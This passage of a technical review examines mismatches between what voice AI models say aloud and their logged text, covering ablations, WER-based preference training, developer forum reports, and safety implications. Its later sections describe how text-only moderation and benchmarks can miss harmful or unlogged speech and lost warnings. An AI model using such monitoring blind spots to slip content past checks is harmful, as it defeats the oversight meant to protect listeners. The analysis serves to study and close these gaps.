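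Even the clear result on *TELEVAL* is weak evidence about the designs. If MiMo-Audio's scores reflect broken audio, GLM-4-Voice is the only single-network model left in the comparison, and anything unusual about it would look like an effect of interleaving.

One possible cause of the gap is the part of GLM-4-Voice that turns speech tokens into sound. In Zeng and colleagues' test, its tokeniser and decoder alone had a WER of 8.43%, higher than the model's whole mismatch rate on *TELEVAL*. The two figures come from different recordings, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but the tokeniser and decoder could account for the entire gap. A thinker-talker model with the same tokeniser and decoder might do no better.

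The models' training also differs. Qwen2.5-Omni may rank first in all three sources because Qwen Team trained its talker to prefer accurate readings. A developer could train an interleaved model in a similar way. The models are also built on different language models and write different answers, and answers with fewer rare names or digits are easier for speech to match.

Models with similar designs can also differ widely. Moshika-vis, a version of Moshi that accepts images, averages 82.1% on *VoiceAssistant-Eval*, while Moshika averages 68.8%. That difference of 13 percentage points is larger than the gap between GLM-4-Voice and any thinker-talker model on the benchmark.

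Speech-Omni-Lite and Qwen2.5-Omni are both thinker-talker models, but in Tao and colleagues' tests, Speech-Omni-Lite had an average word error rate of 18.5%, compared with 2.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The gap may be partly due to how Speech-Omni-Lite's talker learned to use the language model's hidden states. At first, Tao and colleagues trained the talker on hidden states that the language model produced while transcribing speech. The talker worked well on transcription but failed when the language model was answering questions. They suspect that the hidden states differ between the two tasks even when the words are the same.

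To fix this, Tao and colleagues took ordinary recordings with transcripts and had a language model write a question that each transcript could answer. This gave them about 1.45 million question-answer pairs without recording any new speech. But a question invented to fit an existing sentence doesn't involve the reasoning that a real one does, so the hidden states in training still differ from those in use. They accept that their method can't avoid some of this difference.

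## Experiments that change the model and measure the mismatch

An ablation changes one part of a model and keeps the rest the same, so unlike a comparison of released models, it can show what makes the speech match the text. Few published ablations seem to measure the mismatch, and some experiments that look like ablations change more than one thing.

### Narrowing the talker

Gong trained MiniMind-O, the tiny thinker-talker model, with talkers of three widths. The width is the number of values in the vector that the talker computes at each step. The model has a dense version, which uses all of its parameters for every token, and a mixture-of-experts version, which uses only some of them for each token. The table gives the CER between the response text and the recogniser transcript.

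| Version | Talker width | Average | Short answers | Medium answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 768 | 0.090 | 0.153 | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Dense | 512 | 0.175 | 0.271 | 0.246 | 0.098 |
| Dense | 384 | 0.277 | 0.390 | 0.187 | 0.405 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 768 | 0.090 | 0.208 | 0.053 | 0.027 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 512 | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 384 | 0.328 | 0.376 | 0.278 | 0.431 |

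Halving the width of the dense model's talker removes about 27 million of the model's 115 million parameters and triples its average CER. Gong attributes the increase to the talker having to predict all eight codes in each frame of audio from the same vector. A narrow vector therefore limits every code, even though the thinker has already chosen the words.

Some of the narrower talkers' extra errors may come from their starting weights rather than their width. Gong's training code initializes a new talker with the thinker's last four layers, but only if the two have the same width. The thinker is 768 wide, so only the widest talker could start from trained layers. Training a 768-wide talker from scratch would show how many of the extra errors come from this difference.

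The averages rise at every step, but the results by answer length are erratic. The mixture-of-experts model did better on short answers with a 512-wide talker than with a 768-wide one, and the dense model did better on medium answers at 384 than at 512. There is no obvious reason why a narrower talker would help at those lengths, so a few unusual answers probably dominate each group.

This happened in Gong's 20-question English test, where the dense model gave eight short answers, 11 medium ones and one long one. All of the short group's errors came from the telephone question, just as the speed-of-light answer dominated the medium group's errors. So neither test shows whether longer answers go wrong more often.

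The speed-of-light answer added 0.07 to the average of those 20 questions. If the width experiment used a test of about the same size, one such answer could account for most of the dense model's rise from 0.090 to 0.175 at width 512. It would take two or three to explain the rise to 0.277 at width 384, where the mixture-of-experts model got worse by even more. The evidence that a 384-wide talker is too narrow is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a 512-wide one is.

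In a more controlled experiment, Gong froze the thinker and varied only the small adapter layers through which the talker reads and predicts speech codes. Enlarging the output adapters helped more than enlarging the input ones. But Gong measured how well the talker predicted the codes of existing recordings, so the effect on the words it speaks is unknown.

### Which thinker layer feeds the talker

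MiniMind-O's thinker has eight layers, and each one updates the vectors from the layer before. Gong takes the talker's input from a middle layer. A vector from the start identifies the current token but contains little about its context, which can determine the pronunciation. For example, the Mandarin character 地 can be read as "de" or "di" depending on the sentence. A vector from the last layer contains the context, but by then the network has specialised it for choosing the next text token, which makes it a noisier guide to sound.

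Gong reports that taking the vector from too deep in the thinker raised the CER, but gives no figures. The case against using the earliest layers rests on the argument about pronunciation.

Other developers have chosen different inputs for the talker. Qwen2.5-Omni's talker receives both hidden representations and text tokens. According to *An LLM Is All You Need*, the developers of Qwen3-Omni stopped passing on the hidden representations of text because they considered the tokens equally informative. The talker in *An LLM Is All You Need* receives only text tokens. These models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from their mismatch rates which input is best.

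### Letting the talker see text early

The cleanest ablation is in *An LLM Is All You Need*, which varies how far the text runs ahead of the speech. The team trained four talkers with leads of zero, two, four and six 80-millisecond frames. All four had the same starting model, training data and number of training steps. Each then read the text of 150 held-out dialogues three times, and a recogniser transcribed the first 32 seconds of each.

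The WER was 0.199 higher with no lead than with a lead of four frames (95% confidence interval 0.186 to 0.212). It was almost four times as high, so the two rates were roughly 27% and 7%. A lead of two frames was enough to close most of the gap.

The true ratio is probably higher because the reference texts join consecutive utterances without a space, which adds false errors to every talker's score. If each score gains about the same number of false errors, the difference between two talkers barely changes, but their ratio moves closer to one.

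The talker's design suggests why early text helps. Like Moshi, it pairs a large network with a smaller one that picks each frame's eight codes. The large network receives text only up to the previous frame, so with no lead, it has not yet received the token for "two" when the sound of "two" has to begin. The smaller network has the token, but it must choose the first codes before the large network has processed that word. A long medicine name is even harder, because it may be split into several tokens that arrive one per frame, and the talker has to start saying it when it has only the first. Pronunciation can also depend on the next word, as with "the" before a vowel. A lead of four frames is 320 milliseconds, enough time for a short word.

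The types of error fit this explanation. Substitutions made up about two thirds of the gap and insertions most of the rest, while deletions hardly changed. Without early text, the talker still skipped few words, but it often said a wrong word in place of the right one. Each frame of lead delays the start of speech by 80 milliseconds.

The team trained only one talker for each lead, so the confidence interval doesn't cover differences between training runs. But when the team repeated its evaluation of another talker's recipe with the same inputs, the WER rose from 0.088 to 0.103, a change far smaller than 0.199. The test also used prepared transcripts instead of text from a live thinker, so it measures only the talker's errors.

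The talker with a WER of 0.088 replaced an earlier one with a WER of 0.128. This comparison is not an ablation, as the paper acknowledges, because the new talker learned from filtered data, received a transcript of its voice sample and used a different encoding of the text. It also started from the old talker's weights, so it had more training in total. If the new talker's WER was really 0.103, the improvement shrinks from 0.040 to 0.025.

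The paper also reports an effect of temperature, the sampling setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. The team used 0.8 for the main speech code. At 0.5, between 8% and 11% of demonstration conversations fell silent after the first few turns. *TELEVAL* goes further and always picks the most probable token. In a talker like this one, that could cause silences that users of the normal settings would rarely encounter.

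### Turning word errors into a training signal

The filter on the new talker's data is a simple way to use WER in training. It removed recordings whose WER against their own transcripts was above 15%, along with other faulty examples, and kept 36,996 of 60,926. Developers can also train on the model's own mistakes:

1. Have the model speak the same response text several times.
2. Transcribe each recording with a recogniser.
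3. Compute the WER of each transcript against the text.
4. Train the model to make recordings with a low WER more likely.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does the last step with pairs of recordings, a good one *y*⁺ and a bad one *y*⁻. It minimises:

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(*y*⁺) / π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻) / π₀(*y*⁻))])

Here π is the probability the model gives to a recording, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds. The loss falls as the model makes the good recording more likely, relative to the bad one, than the frozen copy does.

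Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores a group of recordings and compares each score with the group's average. If three recordings of the tablet answer are perfect and a fourth says "ten" instead of "two", training makes the fourth less likely and the others more likely. If all four are perfect, the model learns nothing from WER. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the CER reward is at its maximum for most recordings. It therefore adds a second reward based on the probability the recogniser assigns to the correct text, which can distinguish recordings with identical transcripts.

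Qwen Team used DPO to train Qwen2.5-Omni's talker to favor accurate readings. This was the second of three training stages, after the talker had learned to continue speech in context and before the team fine-tuned it on particular speakers. DPO reduced WER from 2.72% to 2.33% on an English test set, from 1.70% to 1.42% on a Chinese one, and from 7.97% to 6.54% on a deliberately difficult one, which are relative reductions of 14% to 18%. But the model was reading supplied texts, so these figures don't measure how often its speech differs from the text of its own replies.

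Later training can undo some of the gain. After the third stage, the WER on the difficult set ranged from 6.43% to 7.25% across four voices. For the worst voice, about half of the improvement from DPO had disappeared.

Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, compared a model's speech with the text of its own replies. Their 2025 system had picked the best of ten recordings for each reply, but here they used sets of ten to build training pairs. Both recordings in a pair had the same response text, and the rejected one had a WER higher by at least a set margin. Training on about 61,000 of these pairs reduced the WER from 6.1% to 3.3%.

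Adding pairs for audio quality and for the content of the text reduced the WER further, to 1.0%, but it is unclear how much of this extra gain comes from saying the right words. The joint training used more than twice as many pairs, and it improved the sound of the speech, which probably made it easier to transcribe. It also made the replies less repetitive and some of them more generic, so the model may have been speaking easier text. The fall from 6.1% to 3.3% is better evidence about speech training because every pair in that training held the text constant.

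A single score for a whole recording doesn't identify which part was wrong. If the talker's only mistake is saying "ten", the penalty still applies to every speech token, including those for the correct words. *M5-TTS* (2026), a text-to-speech model, instead finds which characters differ in the transcript and adjusts the reward for the audio frames where they occur. Its training generates eight recordings of each text and also rewards suitable pauses and a close match to the target voice.

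### Training speech to suit the recogniser

A model trained this way learns to produce speech that the recogniser transcribes correctly, even though that speech can be wrong. If the talker reads 地 as "di" where it should be "de", a Chinese recogniser may still write the same character, so the misreading is not penalised. Conversely, a correctly pronounced rare surname is penalised if the recogniser misspells it. Over many rounds, training could reinforce such misreadings and discourage correct pronunciations that the recogniser gets wrong.

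*SwanVoice* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using a recogniser that outputs phones, the individual sounds of speech, instead of characters or words. Its reward for pronunciation is:

*r* = exp(−WER)

WER here counts differences in sounds and tones, so "de" and "di" now count as different. A perfect reading scores 1, and a reading with 15% errors scores about 0.86. The total reward is the average of this score and a score for similarity to the target voice.

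WER also doesn't measure how a sentence is delivered. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tested how this limitation affects training, using a Korean text-to-speech model for call centres. They trained it with GRPO, rewarding a low CER and a high likelihood. They then asked 27 people to compare pairs of recordings for natural pitch and flow, and converted the 596 votes into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

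| Model | CER | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO on CER and likelihood | 2.20% | 754 |
| The same, with a reward for voice similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| DPO on listeners' choices, second round | 3.60% | 1190 |

GRPO produced the lowest CER and the lowest Elo score of any system in the listening test. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 396 points means listeners would prefer the original model about 91% of the time. Shin and colleagues also found that the pitch range had narrowed, making the speech nearly monotone. The improvement in CER is less certain than the loss of naturalness, because the test had only 50 texts.

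Adding a reward for voice similarity didn't fix the flat delivery, and it caused a new mismatch. The model often failed to stop after saying the text, which raised the character error rate (CER) to 42.63%.

Training on listeners' choices restored the varied pitch. Each round used only 200 pairs of recordings that people had compared. After the second round, listeners rated the model slightly above the original, although the 40-point lead is too small to be sure of with so few votes. The model had the highest listener rating, but its CER was higher than the original's and about 64% higher than that of the model trained with GRPO.

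Shin and colleagues didn't train a model on CER alone, so it is unclear how much of the flattening comes from the CER reward. Likelihood made up 40% of the combined reward, and monotonous speech may score well on it because it is predictable.

*Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* uses a similar pair of rewards and reports more natural pauses. After training, its model also spoke a Chinese word it had previously skipped. But the evidence about pauses appears to come from individual examples, whereas Shin and colleagues ran a listening test. The two findings are compatible, since a voice can pause in the right places and still be monotone. *EmphTTS* (2026) accepts the finding about flat delivery and adds a reward for stressing the right words.

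There is less evidence for voice models that write their own replies. Arora and colleagues ranked five systems by how closely the emotion in their speech matched that of a human speaker, with 1 as the best rank. The original model averaged 2.29. The version trained jointly on text, audio quality, WER and emotion averaged 3.00, which is worse even though emotion was one of the training goals. Arora and colleagues suggest that the reward for the text encouraged safe, generic replies with less emotion. They report no emotion rank for the model trained only on WER, so the effect of that training on delivery is unknown.

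In the Qwen Team's tests, listeners rated Qwen2.5-Omni's speech about as natural as human recordings. In Chinese, the model scored 4.46 to 4.51 out of 5, and the human recordings scored 4.51. These ratings came after the third training stage, which was partly meant to improve naturalness. They suggest that any damage from DPO can be repaired, but they don't show whether DPO caused any.

### Does training the text change the speech?

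Developers often use preference training to make a model's replies more helpful or safer. In a voice model, they can apply it to the text tokens alone and rely on the speech to change with the text.

Arora and colleagues tested this directly. They had a language model rate candidate replies for coherence and relevance, then used DPO to change only the probability of the text. They transcribed the resulting speech with Whisper and had another language model score the transcripts out of 10. The average score rose from 6.18 to 6.33, and the share of replies scoring below 5 fell from 10.2% to 7.1%, so the improvements in the text carried over to the speech. Applying DPO to the text and speech together brought no additional gain.

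Arora and colleagues don't report the same scores for the response text, so we can't tell whether some of the improvement was lost in speech. They also don't give the WER after text-only training, which would show whether the mismatch grew. The judges in training and testing were both Qwen2.5 models and may favor the same kinds of replies. And coherence depends on the whole reply, so a small average gain doesn't show that every refusal learned in text would also appear in speech.

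Including the speech tokens in DPO can worsen the mismatch. *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) describes an interleaved model in which DPO on all tokens misaligned some of the text and audio. The team suspected that the training had damaged the model's ability to generate speech tokens, and excluded those tokens from later DPO training.

This doesn't contradict the success of training on WER, because the model can learn different things from the two kinds of pairs. When two recordings have the same text and one contains a wrong word, the model should learn the difference between their speech tokens. When a judge prefers one reply for its content, the speech tokens differ mostly because the words do. DPO still adjusts the probability of all those tokens, and an interleaved model such as GLM-4-Voice generates at least two speech tokens for every text token.

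*WavAlign* also compares training on text tokens with training on all tokens, in both an interleaved model and a parallel one. Its human ratings are based on transcripts, so they can't show whether either training method changed the mismatch.

The model in Arora and colleagues' direct test generates text and speech with a single network. A thinker-talker model could behave differently if a developer retrains only the thinker. When the talker takes the thinker's hidden states as input, retraining may produce states unlike those the talker was trained on, even for familiar words. Tao and colleagues suspected that a similar shift caused their talker's early failures. A talker that takes only text tokens as input, like the one in *An LLM Is All You Need*, avoids this problem because retraining the thinker doesn't change the token for a word such as "not".

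## Mismatches reported by users of deployed voice systems

Developers who build on a commercial voice service receive audio and a transcript from the provider, and some have posted cases where the two disagree. Most of these posts concern OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets developers put OpenAI's voice models into their own apps and phone lines, either directly or through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Typically, the developer takes the transcript from a saved log but relies on someone's memory of the conversation for the spoken words.

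### Where the provider transcript comes from

OpenAI describes the transcript in its *Realtime* reference as a "model-generated transcription of audio output" and states that one is always present when the output is audio. These statements do not guarantee that the transcript matches the spoken words, or specify whether it is the response text or a recogniser's output. OpenAI does specify that a separate recogniser transcribes the user's speech, and it advises developers to treat that transcript as a rough guide.

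Two clues suggest that customers receive the response text. First, OpenAI explains in its *Realtime conversations* guide that the model doesn't have enough information to align the transcript precisely with the audio. A recogniser that worked from the audio could usually supply the time of each word. Second, Saurabh M (2025) reported codes for audio tokens in the model's text output in a Microsoft forum post, *Azure OpenAI gpt-realtime generating voice response despite text-only setting*. This suggests that one network generates both text and audio tokens, though a recogniser built on a similar network might leak the same codes.

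The transcript can also affect what the model does next. According to OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API*, the service drops some audio tokens from the conversation history when a transcript is available, to save tokens. After a mismatch, the model may continue from the transcript instead of from what it said. For example, if the model told a caller to take ten tablets but the transcript recorded "two", the caller might hear "two" when asking it to repeat the dose, with no sign that the dose had changed.

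OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* help page warns users of the consumer app that voice transcripts "are not verbatim records", and lists overlapping speech, background noise and fast conversation as causes. Noise explains errors in the user's words better than errors in the model's. The app keeps audio clips from its two real-time voice modes for 30 days, so a disputed reply can be checked against the audio during that time.

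### A different word in the speech

In an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Issue with Mismatch Between Realtime Audio and Transcription Text*, the developer of a vocabulary lesson reported hearing "please repeat after me, apple" while the text had "banana" instead of "apple". The developer did not name the model or include a recording, and nobody from OpenAI replied.

A recogniser is unlikely to confuse "apple" with "banana", because they sound so different. The cause may have been timing, since the lesson taught "apple", "banana" and "orange" in that order. The service generates audio faster than the app plays it, so the app might have shown the text for "banana" while the user was still hearing "apple". Saving each piece of audio with the ID of its transcript would show whether timing was the cause.

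A second user in the thread reported errors in Japanese that timing explains less well. The voice said "Thursday to Friday" where the text had "Monday to Friday", and 111,000 yen where the text had 11,000. In Japanese, the second error adds only one syllable at the front, *jū* ("ten"), but makes the price about ten times too high. The user said the same mistakes came back every time, which suggests a systematic misreading rather than an occasional sampling error.

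The same user could partly correct the speech by telling the model to write "11 thousand yen" instead of "11,000 yen". If that worked as described, the written form influenced the pronunciation, as it would if the speech followed the response text.

A third user guessed that the speech model and Whisper were working separately and that one of them had misheard. OpenAI handles the user's speech this way, so the guess may not explain an error in the model's own speech.

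### Speech that the transcript leaves out

The most detailed report, *Bug Report*, comes from a 2026 voice study inside an online survey. The study used gpt-realtime-2 through Azure to advise people on protection plans for their devices. When a user in Germany asked for a plan, the model correctly listed six. It then offered to cancel the user's subscription and gave an expiry date of 7/21, although nobody had mentioned a subscription or a date. The log entry for 1 June includes the list but stops at "I", the first word of the offer to cancel.

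The group reports that the user heard 41 words and that the log contains only the first 21. The post reproduces the log entry but has no recording of the other 20 words. The group says it received no warning or error signal, and no company reply appears under the post.

The off-topic speech and the missing text may have separate causes. A faulty browser couldn't have produced a sentence about a subscription, so the speech must have come from the model or the service. But the app could have lost the text. The group used WebRTC, a browser standard for live audio, which carries the sound and the transcript over separate channels. The service sends the full transcript again in a final event, and checking that event would show whether the missing text ever existed. The user is unlikely to have cut off the text by interrupting, because that should have stopped the audio too.

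An earlier thread, *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling*, has better evidence because it links to recordings and complete logs of two sessions. In one, the audio contains more than twice as much speech as the transcript and becomes chaotic and repetitive. In the other, the voice reads the transcribed text in Russian and then switches to Japanese.

The author had asked the model to reply and also to call a function in the developer's own code that set an emotion. The function's arguments sometimes appeared in the transcript, and the author guessed that this disrupted the audio. Some other users reported similar speech without using functions, so if their accounts are right, this can't be the whole explanation.

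Several developers reported the same monologue. In *Hallucination from Realtime audio API*, it begins "I just got promoted at work today. But it's bittersweet", and the speaker then wishes Dad were there. A later post in *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling* quotes nearly the same words, apparently from a model released in June 2025. In December 2025, a developer for car dealerships reported it in *Realtime API*, with gpt-realtime-2025-08-28. The model said it during a phone call while waiting for a result from another program, and the caller said it was weird. The developer had a recording, but the transcript didn't contain the speech.

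These matching accounts from apparently unconnected developers are stronger evidence than any single account. A bad line can't produce the same story for different companies, although phone connections can clip or slur words, as the dealership developer had noticed. The repetition also makes it less likely that someone else's private conversation had leaked into the call, as a user in the December thread suspected, because one private conversation would be unlikely to resurface months later with a different model.

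One user guessed that the monologues were scripts for testing emotional voices. Another claimed to trigger them by staying silent while the model asked twice whether anyone was there. Memorised training text could also explain the repetition. Nobody from OpenAI confirms any of these explanations in the threads.

### Missing speech and faulty transcripts

Other OpenAI users describe audio that ends partway through the text, but they provide no recording or log. One of them also heard clicks during playback, so the connection or the audio player may have caused the problem.

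In *Using azure openai realtime API, I sometimes get no audio response*, a developer reports receiving only text after requesting both text and audio. In September 2025, a forum moderator working for Microsoft said the likely cause was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. This diagnosis is probably a guess, because it involves a text-to-speech engine and OpenAI says the service has no separate text-to-speech step.

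A similar report about Google's gemini-live-2.5-flash-native-audio appears on the forum of LiveKit, which makes software for connecting voice agents. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio skipping letters during "Spelling Out" tasks*, a developer had told the model to spell callers' names back to them. The transcript showed all eight letters of T-H-O-M-P-S-O-N, but the voice might skip both Os or say them too fast to be heard.

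The developer suspected that the part of the model that generates audio was dropping tokens. A poor connection could also cut out a sound as short as "O". Recording the audio as it arrived from Google, before playback, would distinguish between the two causes. Google didn't reply in the thread, and another user suggested switching to a separate text-to-speech program.

The fault can also be in the transcript. The developer who started the December thread found game data, program code and codes for audio tokens in 14 messages in phone call transcripts, affecting three users. The developer first concluded that callers had heard normal speech, because they didn't react to the strange content, but later said that callers had kept asking whether anyone could hear them, so perhaps no audio had played. The developer had no call recordings and couldn't tell which had happened.

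A person who said they worked on the Realtime API team replied and asked for the details by email, but the thread ends without an explanation of the fault. None of the other threads has a reply from anyone who identifies themselves as an OpenAI employee.

### When the user interrupts

The service generates audio faster than it plays, so when the user interrupts, the model may already have produced several sentences of speech and text that the user hasn't heard. The service then has to remove the unplayed part from the conversation, a step OpenAI calls truncation. Otherwise the model will respond as if the user had heard everything.

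Who does this depends on the connection. With WebRTC or SIP, a standard for phone calls over the internet, OpenAI's server keeps track of how much audio has played and truncates the reply automatically. With a WebSocket, a general-purpose two-way data connection, the developer's program has three jobs:

1. Stop playback and discard the audio still waiting to play.
2. Work out how many milliseconds of the reply the user heard.
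3. Send that number to the server, which removes the rest.

OpenAI says that truncation deletes the server's copy of the text, so that the model's context contains nothing the user didn't hear. But truncation doesn't give the developer a corrected transcript, so a developer who has already saved the text still has the longer version.

Users in *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript* found that truncation didn't work as described. One user interrupted long answers in OpenAI's demonstration program, and the transcripts included text for 5 to 10 seconds of speech the user never heard. To test whether the model's record was also wrong, the user told it to give three facts without repeating itself, then interrupted before it had said the first. When the model resumed, it went straight to the third. Another user interrupted the model at 5 while it was counting to 50 and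 asked how far it had got. It gave a number in the 20s or 30s.

These tests suggest that the fault affected both the developer's log and what the model treated as already said. The original poster noticed an improvement a few weeks later, but later users still had the problem. The thread is undated, so current models may behave differently.

Truncation can also remove too much. In *OpenAI Realtime How to correctly truncate a live streaming conversation*, a developer using Twilio, a service that connects phone calls to software, reports that truncation deleted words the caller had already heard. The developer's program calculated how much audio had played by subtracting one timestamp from another, so an error in either would put the cut in the wrong place.

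Amazon's voice model, Nova Sonic, sends a "speculative" transcript before the audio and a "final" one after it, according to *Event flow sequence* from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS describes the speculative text as a preview of the planned speech, so a log that keeps only this version may include words the user never heard because of an interruption. The final version should be a better record, but its arrival after the audio doesn't prove that a speech recogniser produced it from that audio.

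### Turning reports into a rate

Forum reports can show that a failure happens in deployed systems and what form it takes, especially when they include a recording and a log. They can't show how often it happens, because people post about strange monologues and not about ordinary replies. Users can also miss a mismatch such as a wrong weekday unless they read the text while listening.

*Bug Report* comes closest to giving a rate. It reports two or three cases in about two weeks of testing, but not the number of replies. At 10 replies a day, the rate would be about 1.4% to 2.1%. At 100 a day, it would be about 0.14% to 0.21%.

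To measure the rate, a developer could save the following for every reply:

- the audio as it arrived from the service
- a recording of what the user's device or phone line played
- the final transcript, with the reply's ID and its status (completed, cancelled, failed or incomplete)
- the time of any interruption and how much audio had played by then

Over a WebSocket, the developer has to save the audio as it arrives, because OpenAI's final events contain the transcript but no sound. Keeping both this audio and a recording of what the user's device played helps locate the fault. If a word is in the service's audio but missing from the device recording, the connection or the player lost it. If both recordings have "apple" and the transcript for that reply has "banana", playback didn't cause the mismatch.

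The developer would then check a random sample of replies with a speech recogniser and human listeners, and report the share with a confirmed mismatch. Interrupted replies need a separate count that covers only the part that played.

Developers need large samples to find rare faults. If a monologue interrupts one reply in 1,000, they have to check about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A prompt that worked once is also worth repeating, because OpenAI reports that even a low temperature doesn't make the audio deterministic.

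Comparing the length of the audio with the number of words in the transcript could reveal some of the extra speech without transcribing the audio. At 150 words a minute, the 21 logged words in *Bug Report* should take about 8 seconds, and the 41 that the user reportedly heard would take about 16. This check would miss "apple" in place of "banana", and "Thursday" in place of "Monday", because the length barely changes. The timing of the service's events would be a less reliable sign of extra speech. In *Crazy Hallucinations by Realtime API unrecorded in transcript*, a developer testing a phone-ordering system asked for two bratwursts and heard about 30 seconds on race relations in the United States. Another user had noticed that in such cases, the event marking the end of the audio came long after the one marking the end of the response. But long replies could cause the same delay, since the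 service finishes generating them well before they finish playing.

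## Which mismatches matter for safety

Most mismatches that users have reported were strange or annoying, and few could have hurt anyone. How much a mismatch matters depends on what happens if the listener acts on it and how likely the listener is to notice it. Someone on a call about a car would probably notice a monologue about a promotion, but could easily miss a wrong price in a fluent sentence.

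### Mismatches ranked by consequence

The order below is a judgement about likely harm, not a count of injuries.

| Mismatch | What could follow | Does it occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instruction | The listener acts on a wrong dose, number or name | Wrong numbers and names, yes. A reversed instruction is only a possibility |
| Lost warning | The listener follows advice without its conditions | Speech that stops early, probably. A lost safety warning is only a possibility |
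| Harmful speech with no text | The listener hears abuse or dangerous advice that no text monitor can catch | Unlogged speech, yes. Dangerous content is only a possibility |
| Misleading record | An investigator, or the model itself, relies on words that nobody heard | Yes, after interruptions |
| Lost refusal | The model refuses in text and complies in speech | Only a possibility |

Changed instructions matter most for safety because they sound like ordinary advice. The evidence for wrong numbers and names is fairly good. A user reported hearing 111,000 yen where the text had 11,000, Qwen3-Omni said "lender" for "London", and a listener in Tee and colleagues' test of text-to-speech programs noted "2" for "2,000". None of these errors involved a medicine, but the designs described earlier treat doses no more carefully than prices.

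The evidence for reversed instructions is weaker. In the TED talk example, a recogniser rather than a voice model dropped the "not", and benchmarks of voice models don't count negations separately. The talker in *An LLM Is All You Need* skipped few words even without early text, which suggests that omissions are rarer than substitutions. But a model can also lose a negation through substitution, by saying "now" for "not", and in "can't" the negation may depend on one final consonant.

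Warnings often come at the end of a reply, so they can be lost when speech stops early. In Tao and colleagues' results, Freeze-Omni and Baichuan-Omni-1.5 seem to stop speaking early, but the paper doesn't report what the missing endings contained.

Some replies count as safe only because of a single sentence. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models sensitive questions, for example about pregnancy or layoffs, with other people audible in the background. Gemini-3-Pro showed awareness of the bystanders in 94.3% of cases, mostly by warning the user that the setting wasn't private and then answering anyway. If a voice model wrote such a warning but didn't speak it, the user and the bystanders would hear the kind of direct answer that the benchmark counts as a failure. A full refusal is safer in this respect, because leaving out one of its sentences reveals nothing.

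It is also hard for a speech generator to turn a refusal into compliance by accident, because it would have to produce dozens of words that aren't in the text, and those words would have to form usable instructions. A one-word slip could turn "I can't help with that" into "I can help with that", but the audio still wouldn't contain any instructions. The lower safety scores for Listen-Write-Speak's spoken text come from a comparison of two written versions, so they aren't evidence that refusals in the text go missing from the audio.

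Speech with no corresponding text is the hardest case for a text monitor. There is nothing for the monitor to read, so a better text classifier wouldn't reduce the risk. Users have recorded such speech. The reported content was mostly incoherent or off-topic, and the closest to harmful was an unprompted talk about race relations from a phone-ordering system.

Misleading records cause harm later, when someone investigating a complaint reads a warning in the log and wrongly concludes that the user heard it. The evidence that such records occur is better than for most of the other categories, because it includes OpenAI's documentation on interruptions as well as users' reports.

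### Why safety checks read the text

Most tools for finding harmful content analyze text. Text also takes few resources to store and search. The model usually generates it before the matching speech, so a monitor could stop a reply before the user hears it. Developers can also limit safety training to the text tokens.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early version of this arrangement for a commercial voice model. OpenAI ran its text moderation model on transcriptions of the user's audio and the voice model's audio, and blocked replies that the moderation model flagged. A separate classifier analyzed the output audio itself, but it checked only whether the voice was an approved one, not the words spoken.

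A check like this can catch harmful speech missing from the response text only if the transcript is made from the finished audio. The card is also two years old and describes a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so it doesn't show which checks run on gpt-realtime-2. A customer who relies on a provider's moderation should ask whether the moderation runs on the response text or on a recogniser transcript.

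Checking the audio needn't delay a reply much. OpenAI's service generates speech faster than it plays, so a speech recogniser could transcribe the later sentences of a reply while the user is still listening to the first. The first sentence would have to be delayed or played unchecked.

### What three benchmarks score

*TELEVAL*, *VoiceAssistant-Eval* and *VoxSafeBench* include safety tests, but as far as their published methods show, none bases its safety judgements on a transcript of the model's speech.

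*TELEVAL* scores safety and morality from the response text. Its overall score is an average weighted by the number of test items, so a model can offset poor speech-text consistency with higher scores on other tests. MiMo-Audio-Instruct, the least consistent of the 12 models, ranks first for safety with 99.36%. The two most consistent models, Qwen2.5-Omni and LLaMA-Omni2, rank tenth and eleventh.

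*VoiceAssistant-Eval* also judges safety from the response text, using the language model gpt-oss-20b. It multiplies that score by scores for naturalness and for consistency between speech and text, so a model loses points if it fails to say its safe answer or sounds unnatural. The table shows the component scores for three models, all out of 100.

| Model | Safety of the text | Naturalness | Consistency | Final safety score |
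|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze-Omni | 92.3 | 88 | 98.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 62.4 | 88 | 81.3 | 44.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | 91.4 | 52 | 93.5 | 44.4 |

Kimi-Audio and Mini-Omni2 have almost the same final score, although Kimi-Audio's text is far safer and its speech follows the text more closely. Kimi-Audio scores lower than Freeze-Omni almost entirely because its speech sounds less natural. GPT-4o-Audio's final score of 74.5 is also below Freeze-Omni's, despite its higher scores for text safety (94.1) and consistency (99.0). *VoiceAssistant-Eval* attributes Freeze-Omni's lead to explicit alignment training, but the component scores don't support that, because four models have about equally safe text and Freeze-Omni sounds the most natural of them.

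Multiplying the safety score by consistency is also a weak test of whether the safe answer reached the listener. Dropping "not" from the two-tablets instruction lowers its consistency only to about 90%, so a model could reverse the meaning of every reply this way and lose only about a tenth of its safety score.

The judge, gpt-oss-20b, seems reliable. It agreed with people 98.9% of the time on a sample of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's safety answers. Improving how the text is judged would therefore add little compared with also judging a transcript of the speech.

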